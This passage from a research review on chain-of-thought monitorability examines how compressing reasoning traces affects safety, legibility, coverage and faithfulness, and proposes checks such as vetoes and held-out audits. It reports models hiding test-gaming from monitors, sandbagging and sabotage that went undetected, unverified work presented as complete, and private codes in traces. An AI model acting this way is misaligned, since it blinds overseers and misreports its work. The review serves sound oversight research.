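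Anwar and colleagues describe this as transfer between tasks. Training shapes the trace to help produce a high-reward answer, and a monitor later uses the trace to predict something about the model's behaviour. This works only if the information the monitor needs survives training in a usable form. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), divides a monitor's shortfall into information missing from the trace and information the monitor fails to extract. The Qwen3-8B traces that no longer mentioned the medical cue had the first problem. The Qwen3-4B traces that mentioned it only as confirmation are closer to the second, and a better monitor might have caught some of them.

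This could also explain why the user's opinions stayed visible when the medical cues did not. The model has to work out someone's views before it can adapt an answer to them, so it may need to reason about the user's profile. On a medical question, it can build a clinical case for the suggested diagnosis without mentioning what its colleagues believe. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

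Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training directly against a monitor of the trace can make the trace less informative. A length penalty at least doesn't target the sentences that a monitor looks for.

### Safety, hallucination and other languages

Training for shorter traces can also change the model's behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after compression on four tests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that an automated judge considers safe. AgentHarm measures how far a model completes harmful multi-step tasks, so lower is better. FaithEval asks questions that the supplied text doesn't answer and counts how often the model admits this. MMLU-ProX measures accuracy in 29 languages.

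The widest comparison used Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues tested two versions of L1, an instruction to "Be concise", TokenSkip (which removes individual tokens), and their own method, which trains the model on pairs of responses where the shorter one is also better.

| Method | HarmBench | AgentHarm (lower is better) | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX | Tokens per HarmBench trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 682 |
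| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 505 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 500 |
| Preference pairs | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 648 |

L1-Exact increased unsafe responses on HarmBench from about 125 to 165 out of 400, while the model did slightly better on the FaithEval and multilingual tests. With 400 requests, a safety drop of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance, but this 10-point drop is harder to dismiss. The automated judge agreed with people on 90% of a sample of 513 responses, and it marked safe responses as unsafe about as often as it marked unsafe ones as safe.

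The results do not show that shorter traces are themselves less safe. TokenSkip shortened the HarmBench traces slightly more than either version of L1 but lost only 3.5 points. The instruction to be concise made the traces longer, yet the score fell by 5.8 points. On a different model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, averaging its weights with those of another model shortened the HarmBench traces by 84% and raised the score from 71.5% to 75.2%.

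Other models lost different things. L1 hardly changed DeepScaleR-1.5B's HarmBench score but lowered its FaithEval score from 51.0% to between 34.6% and 36.6%. The Thinkless method lowered another 1.5-billion-parameter model's FaithEval score from 53.2% to 36.4%, even though the model's traces on that test became longer. VeriThinker left a 7-billion-parameter model's HarmBench score almost unchanged but cut its multilingual accuracy from 35.5% to 25.3%.

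Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Compression may overwrite parts of the model shaped by earlier safety training, or it may remove text in which the model would have considered whether a request was harmful. Neither explains the effect of instructing the model to be concise, since the instruction didn't change the model and made the HarmBench traces longer.

They also argue that developers can shorten traces while preserving these other qualities. Their preference-trained Qwen3-8B wrote 19.3% less on two maths tests without losing accuracy, and stayed within 1 point of the original on three of four trustworthiness tests. But its HarmBench traces were only 5% shorter, and its traces on two sets of AIME problems became longer. This weaker compression may partly explain why the model lost less of these qualities.

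Even a score designed to expose such trade-offs can hide them. Zeng and colleagues combine quality and brevity by squaring the ratio of the new test score to the old one, then multiplying by the square root of the ratio of the old trace length to the new one. Anything above 1 counts as a net benefit. Pruning shortened QwQ-32B-Preview's traces from 1,718 tokens to 847 but lowered its HarmBench score from 64.2% to 54.2%, which means 40 more unsafe responses out of 400. The combined score is still 1.02, a slight net benefit.

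### How far the results apply to frontier models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model Zeng and colleagues tested had 32 billion. GPT-OSS-120B is bigger, but Anwar and colleagues deliberately compressed it to create a problem they could try to repair. None of these experiments compares a leading commercial model before and after its developer's own length training, and outside researchers generally can't do so because they don't have both versions.

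Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Mayne and colleagues measured the simulatability gain of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and found values between 11% and 37%. The gain rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. They mostly used the explanations models give to users, but reached the same conclusions with traces. They did not test the effect of shortening either.

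Explanations from leading models can be misleading for reasons that may be unrelated to length. In one of Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men. Among the proprietary models for which the paper gives figures, about 6% to 9% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction, as this one did.

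The biggest gap is in long tasks where a model acts on its own. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test whether a monitor could still detect hidden objectives in such tasks after length training, but in preliminary trials even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete them reliably enough. Anwar and colleagues describe an example from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included coding tasks the model couldn't finish because necessary tools were missing. Its traces noted this and often discussed explaining it to the user, but its final response could still present unverified work as complete.

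## Pairing scores with checks of clarity and coverage

Removing text improves redundancy and length scores, even if a reader needed that text. To detect when pruning or training has removed too much, a developer needs another measure that gets worse when something necessary is missing. Answer accuracy only partly does this, because a model can leave out much of an argument and still answer correctly.

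### The legibility and coverage rubric

Emmons and colleagues have a language model read each trace and give it two marks from 0 to 4. The table shortens their definitions.

| Mark | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | A few of the relevant ideas and steps |
| 2 | Partly understandable, or in mixed languages | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
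| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All of the necessary steps |

Both marks are based on a reader with the same languages and expertise as the person who wrote the prompt. Legibility measures whether that reader could follow the text, and coverage measures whether they could reach the same output without adding any non-trivial step. The marks are independent, so a trace in Chinese for an English prompt gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step.

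Emmons and colleagues grade only traces from difficult tasks that the model solved. They leave out failures because a confused model tends to write a confused trace, so the marks would partly measure ability. This filter makes it harder to compare traces from before and after length training. If a model solves 80 problems before training and only 70 of them afterwards, the second average omits the 10 it lost, whose traces may have had the largest gaps. It is fairer to compare marks on the problems the model solved both times and to report the lost problems separately.

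Steps 1 to 4 of the clinic trace would probably get full marks. Deleting step 3, which calculates the discount, would lower the coverage mark because the reader would have to do that calculation. Deleting the check in step 5 would probably not change the clarity or coverage mark, since nobody needs it to reach $97.20. The same may be true of the caveat in step 6. So the rubric, unlike a redundancy score, doesn't penalise keeping these two steps, but it doesn't penalise deleting them either.

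### How well the grader works

Emmons and colleagues tested their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in two stages. They began with a chemistry problem and a trace that a person had judged perfect, then made the trace worse by hand, either replacing its explanations with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language or deleting more and more of the derivation. They revised the grader's instructions until its marks matched the ones they expected. The match shows that the grader can apply the definitions, but it isn't an independent test, because they used the same examples to improve the instructions.

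Next, they automatically damaged a larger set of real traces. Encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or switching languages every few words lowered legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. Much of this damage is cruder than the damage length training does. The published checks also don't compare the grader's marks with those of a group of human readers on ordinary traces.

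Five reasoning models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues consider most of these differences negligible. They found no trace that scored below 2 for legibility, though the grader marked some down for being repetitive and circular. Excessive repetition can therefore lower the legibility score, even though the rubric doesn't penalise length itself.

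The marks also depend on the grader and the tasks. GPT-OSS-120B got 96.7% for coverage in this test. The same model got 3.67 out of 4, or 91.8%, when Anwar and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to grade it on GPQA-Diamond. A developer should therefore compare marks only if the grader, its instructions and the tasks stayed the same.

### A complete argument that the model didn't use

Neither mark measures faithfulness. If the clinic's prompt mentioned that the accountant expects a total of $97.20, the model could copy that figure and write steps 1 to 4 afterwards, and the trace would still get full marks for legibility and coverage.

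Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that a faithful trace needs:

- Sufficiency: the trace contains enough information to determine the answer.
- Completeness: once someone has read the trace, the prompt says little more about what the answer will be.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Coverage is closest to sufficiency. The copied total fails on necessity, because the model would still answer $97.20 if someone changed the discount in step 3 to $10.08. To establish this, someone has to change the trace and let the model answer again, since reading the trace is not enough.

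Two models that both write plausible traces can differ widely in how often they acknowledge what influenced their answers. Jia and colleagues studied science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

### Combining the two marks

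An ordinary average lets good legibility make up for poor coverage. A clear trace that contains none of the argument would get 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage, for an average of 2. Anwar and colleagues use the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, which would be 0. With scores of 4 and 1, the ordinary average is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2.

The geometric mean gives much less protection near the top of the scale, where most current models are. Marks of 4 and 3 have an average of 3.5 and a geometric mean of 3.46, so a missing step lowers the combined score by about the same amount either way. Using the lower mark would give 3 and stop a high mark from making up for a low one, but it would ignore improvements in the higher mark. Publishing both marks alongside the combined score avoids the problem.

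### What developers publish

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that leading AI developers regularly publish five kinds of information about their models' traces:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture
- the average legibility mark from 0 to 4
- results from several faithfulness tests
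- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone

They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored for qualities such as informativeness and how easily an outsider could verify the result. They wanted at least one indicator for each condition that monitoring depends on. For readability, legibility tied with a candidate that combined coverage and verbosity, and they chose legibility because it measures readability more directly.

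Measuring legibility is reasonable for detecting garbled or encoded traces, but less helpful for detecting the effects of a length penalty. Compression lowered coverage more than legibility in Anwar and colleagues' experiment. A developer could therefore publish a steady legibility score while its models left out more and more of their reasoning. Faithfulness and monitoring tests might reveal the loss, but only if the missing steps affected their results.

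Davies and Bearman also want developers to calibrate the legibility grader against human ratings, which would fill a gap in the rubric's published checks. They leave the choice of test to the developer, partly to make the indicators harder to game. The drawback is that two companies' figures for the same indicator may not be comparable.

Their audit covers disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They rate all three as fully disclosing how much the trace helps a monitor and partly disclosing the other four items. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests, which should make comparisons easier, although some tests rely on private or restricted data.

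Google DeepMind already reports legibility in the proposed form for its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to Davies and Bearman, the company describes the model's traces as legible and informative but finds the model harder to monitor than past models, so a good legibility rating evidently doesn't rule out worse monitorability.

### Training traces to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore what compression had removed, without using the rubric as a reward. Their method is based on the mutual information between the trace and the model's output, which measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known.

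The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. For each output, the program calculates how probable it is after its own trace, then averages its probability after every trace in the group. The reward is

log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all the traces) ÷ length of the output in tokens

Suppose the clinic's contract doesn't specify what the discount covers, and the model writes four traces. One explains why the discount covers the whole order and ends in $97.20. That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, for an average of 0.35. The logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.35 is 0.83. If the trace had contained only a statement that the model would work out the bill carefully, $97.20 would be about equally likely after all four traces and the reward would be close to 0.

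The method also gives the most informative 25% of traces equal rewards, so training concentrates on the other 75% rather than on making the best traces even more informative. It also limits how much training can change which outputs follow from a given prompt and trace. Without this limit, the model could learn a private code, such as writing "standard terms" whenever it was about to answer $97.20. The trace would then predict the output perfectly, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

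This reward doesn't guarantee good coverage. A trace that only states the answer also makes the output predictable, so it could receive as much reward as one that derives the answer. On the original clinic order, every attempt presumably ends in the same short answer, so all traces would receive similar rewards. The researchers therefore checked separately whether the traces contain more of the argument, using coverage and legibility marks that they kept out of training.

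The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of compression, with the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change.

| Test | Share of the lost combined score recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method also recovered 60.8% of the loss in the worst of four traces for each GPQA-Diamond question. Transfer to AIME was weaker on both measures. Anwar and colleagues used GPQA's main set for both compression and recovery, and that set normally includes the Diamond questions. Unless they removed the overlap, the model's best results came on questions it had been trained on.

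Stopping compression earlier would have achieved much of the same result as recovery. On GPQA-Diamond, recovery raised the combined score from 3.48 to about 3.66, with a median trace of about 384 tokens. Halfway through compression, the model scored 3.62 with a median of 367 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the recovered score was about the same as the halfway score of 3.91. On AIME, it was 3.69, slightly below the halfway score of 3.73. Recovery is still useful for a developer who has only the fully compressed model, but one who controls the compression could skip a training stage by measuring coverage during compression.

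Without prior compression, the method made traces longer. With the looser limit, the original model's average GPQA-Diamond trace grew from 71 to 115 sentences. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains are compatible with concise reasoning.

The method may be more valuable when a model has learned to hide something. Another experiment used a coding model trained to write programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, while its traces concealed this from a monitor. At first, the monitor caught only 1.4% of these programs. After recovery, it caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. Without the limit on how outputs could change, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others. Only 20.7% of the model's programs worked properly without the limit, compared with 48.6% with it.

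### Traces that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a method in which a "speaker" model writes a trace and three "listener" models continue it. A program first cuts the trace to 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, counted from the start, and each listener continues each version until it reaches an answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that ends in its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. A separate stage then trains the speaker to give correct final answers without directly training the text of the trace.

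This reward works only on problems that are difficult for the listeners. Any current model could probably finish the clinic order from an empty trace, so the speaker would get all nine points however badly it explained the bill. A speaker could also get full points by putting the answer in its first line. The trained model doesn't seem to have done this. When the researchers cut its traces short and made it answer immediately, it depended on more of the trace than before training in three of four tests.

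The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B on those four tests. Hint acknowledgement is how often a hint that changed the model's answer appeared in the trace as the reason for it. Legibility is a percentage of the maximum mark on the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, applied here by a different grader.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledgement | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2% |
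| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1% |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2% |
| REMUL, in separate stages | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1% |

REMUL improved accuracy by 1.8 points over the untrained model, but it was 1 point less accurate than training on correct answers alone. The second comparison may be more relevant to a developer, because it shows how much accuracy was lost by making the traces clearer. The strongest evidence is a 3.1-point gain over the untrained model on a set of 3,259 logic puzzles. The other tests have only 120 to 250 questions, so their gains of 0 to 2 points could easily be chance. For a second model, Phi-4, average accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but accuracy on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, fell from 72.3% to 71.6%, a difference of about two questions.

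After training, Qwen3-14B's clearer traces were 0.8% to 8.0% shorter on three of the tests and 2.6% longer on MuSR. Part of the gain in clarity may come from less backtracking, since the trained model wrote words such as "wait" less often. Less backtracking helps a reader only if the missing passages would not have been useful checks.

### Do several scores just make a bigger proxy?

Legibility and coverage are proxies too, so combining them with a redundancy score in one reward only produces a more complicated number for the model to exploit. The model still gains from anything that raises the total, including grading errors.

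Adding coverage removes some bad incentives. With a redundancy score alone, deleting the clinic's discount step might raise the score, but it wouldn't if coverage were weighted heavily enough. Deleting the check in step 5 would still raise the combined score, because no part of that score falls when the check disappears. A new score can also introduce a loophole. Under the rubric, a trace for a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage if it reports a random guess, since that is an honest account of how the model chose. Emmons and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed. They recommend verifying that such guesses are rare.

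Two scores also offer less protection if they make the same mistakes. If each check misses 20% of defective traces and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If one language model does both checks and misses the same traces each time, 20% still get past. Using graders from different model families probably helps, although they may still miss some of the same defects.

The REMUL experiments partly support the objection. Combining both goals in one reward left the model less accurate than before training and less likely to acknowledge hints. Training a model directly on hint acknowledgement raised that measure from 65.9% to 78.4%, but accuracy fell to 46.4% and the model's answers depended less on its traces.

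But the listener reward on its own improved both hint acknowledgement and legibility, neither of which it measured. A model can't easily achieve this by exploiting the reward, so the objection is much weaker if the developer judges the result using measures kept out of training.

### Reward, veto, audit or stopping rule

The optimisation pressure on a coverage score depends on where the developer uses it. If the score is part of the reward, the model gets feedback on every trace and has thousands of chances to find traces that the grader overrates. The score is also only one part of the reward, so a large enough gain in brevity could outweigh a loss of coverage.

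With a veto, the developer prunes a copy of a trace and rejects it if coverage falls below a fixed mark, so brevity can't make up for the lost coverage. This puts little optimisation pressure on the coverage score as long as there are few attempts. But if the grader wrongly passes 5% of copies with a serious gap, a program that keeps producing such copies has a 64% chance of getting one accepted within 20 attempts. If the developer later trains a model on the accepted copies, the veto also filters the training data and can bias it.

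Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the value and limits of vetoes in systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI agent's instructions. If a change fails a fixed mechanical rule, a language model's approval can't override the rejection. The system allows at most three attempts for each kind of rejection. But the model that writes the changes retains earlier objections, and Wahi acknowledges that it may learn to satisfy the grader instead of improving the work. The evidence comes from one author's experience with ten small test sets, so it is more useful as a source of failures to avoid than as proof that the design works.

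One of those failures applies directly to grading traces. While trying to improve an automatic judge, an early version of the system deleted the judge's entire rubric. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the surrounding software replaced each missing rating with a 3 out of 5. This score happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken instructions. A veto should count a missing or unreadable mark as a failure, not as an average result.

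A held-out audit means grading traces after training and keeping the marks out of the reward. Anwar and colleagues used the rubric this way, which makes their recovery results more convincing than if they had trained on it. The audit gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps changing the training until the marks improve. A final set of problems that nobody has used to choose between versions would reduce this problem.

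The developer can also use the same marks to decide when to stop length training, by periodically grading traces on separate problems and stopping when coverage falls too far. Wahi's system similarly raises a warning when the score on training cases rises but the score on held-out cases does not. For GPT-OSS-120B, the second half of training saved few extra tokens on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that stopping early could preserve most of the token savings.

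For these reasons, the best defaults seem to be a veto for pruning and a held-out audit with a stopping rule for training. Adding coverage to the reward may still be worthwhile if the other safeguards can't prevent a serious loss, but the developer would then need a different metric for the audit.

Jia and colleagues add no score to the reward. In one version of their method, the training update stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, so the model must learn to pass information through the trace. They tested their methods on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and report that shortcuts became more visible in the traces. A model can't earn more reward by exploiting this change, but it could still learn to pass information in a form that people misread.

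### Keeping traces away from graders

OpenAI regards direct grading of traces during reinforcement learning as one of the clearest risks to monitorability, because a model may learn to write whatever scores well. It tries to hide traces from the language models that grade a model's work in training, but has not always succeeded. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses cases in which graders had access to traces during the training of some recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

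Hiding a chain of thought from graders doesn't remove every pressure on it. A length penalty needs only a token count, so it can shorten traces that no grader reads. Rewarding only the final output can also affect the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Hadida and colleagues in which such training taught models to obscure their reasoning, including on tasks outside the training set.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better able to control what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code, and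 it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

Shorter traces don't seem to explain the fall in Astra's monitorability. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Davies and Bearman mention another possible cause. According to press reports, Astra uses an architecture that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. If the reports are true, neither a coverage check nor a ban on grading traces could recover the unwritten reasoning.

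### A procedure for the clinic trace

The procedure below is an untested proposal for applying a veto and a human audit to the clinic trace. Suppose an overly aggressive pruner proposes deleting the discount in step 3, the check in step 5 and the caveat in step 6.

1. Keep the original. Store all six steps with the order, the answer and the model's version. Monitors should read this version, because the pruned copy is no longer exactly what the model wrote.
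2. Prune a copy. Only steps 1, 2 and 4 remain, so the copy goes straight from a full price of $108 to a total of $97.20.
3. Recheck the answer. A program recalculates the bill from the order, 72 × $1.50 × 0.9 = $97.20. The copy passes, although its argument has a gap.
4. Grade coverage and legibility with a model that did not do the pruning. The copy might get 4 for legibility but only 3 for coverage, because the reader has to work out the discount. Setting the pass mark at 4 for both is practical for such a short calculation, though it may be too strict for a long one.
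5. Test for losses that the rubric can miss. Give a reader, or another model, only the copy and ask what the total depends on. The copy can't reveal that the discount might cover the first box only. Then change the total in the copy to $97.92, as if the model had used a discount of $10.08, and ask the reader to find the mistake. Without step 3, the reader can tell that the total is wrong but not where the model went wrong.
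6. Restore what failed. Steps 3 and 6 go back in. Step 5 can stay out as long as the program in stage 3 recalculates every bill, since that check is more independent than the model's own. If nobody runs such a program, step 5 should go back too.
7. Repeat stages 3 to 5 once on the restored copy, because deletions that look harmless separately can do harm together. If it still fails, use the original. Further attempts would give a bad copy more chances to get past the grader.
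8. Send a random sample to human reviewers, including copies that passed every check. They should answer the question about the total and look for planted mistakes, not just rate how clear the copy seems.

The clinic keeps five of the original six steps, but the same procedure could remove much more from a trace that checks the total eight times.

Human reviewers need a fairly large sample to find uncommon losses. If 2% of the accepted copies lack an important caveat, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. With 150 copies, the chance falls to 5%. When reviewers find a missing caveat, the developer should look for the same omission in the other copies before changing the pruner, then test the change on orders the reviewers haven't seen.

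The procedure doesn't save computing, because the model has already written the trace and the extra grading uses more. It is mainly worthwhile when people have to read many traces, or when a developer plans to train a model on the pruned copies. In the second case, the developer also needs to audit the trained model on new orders, including some where its first calculation is wrong.
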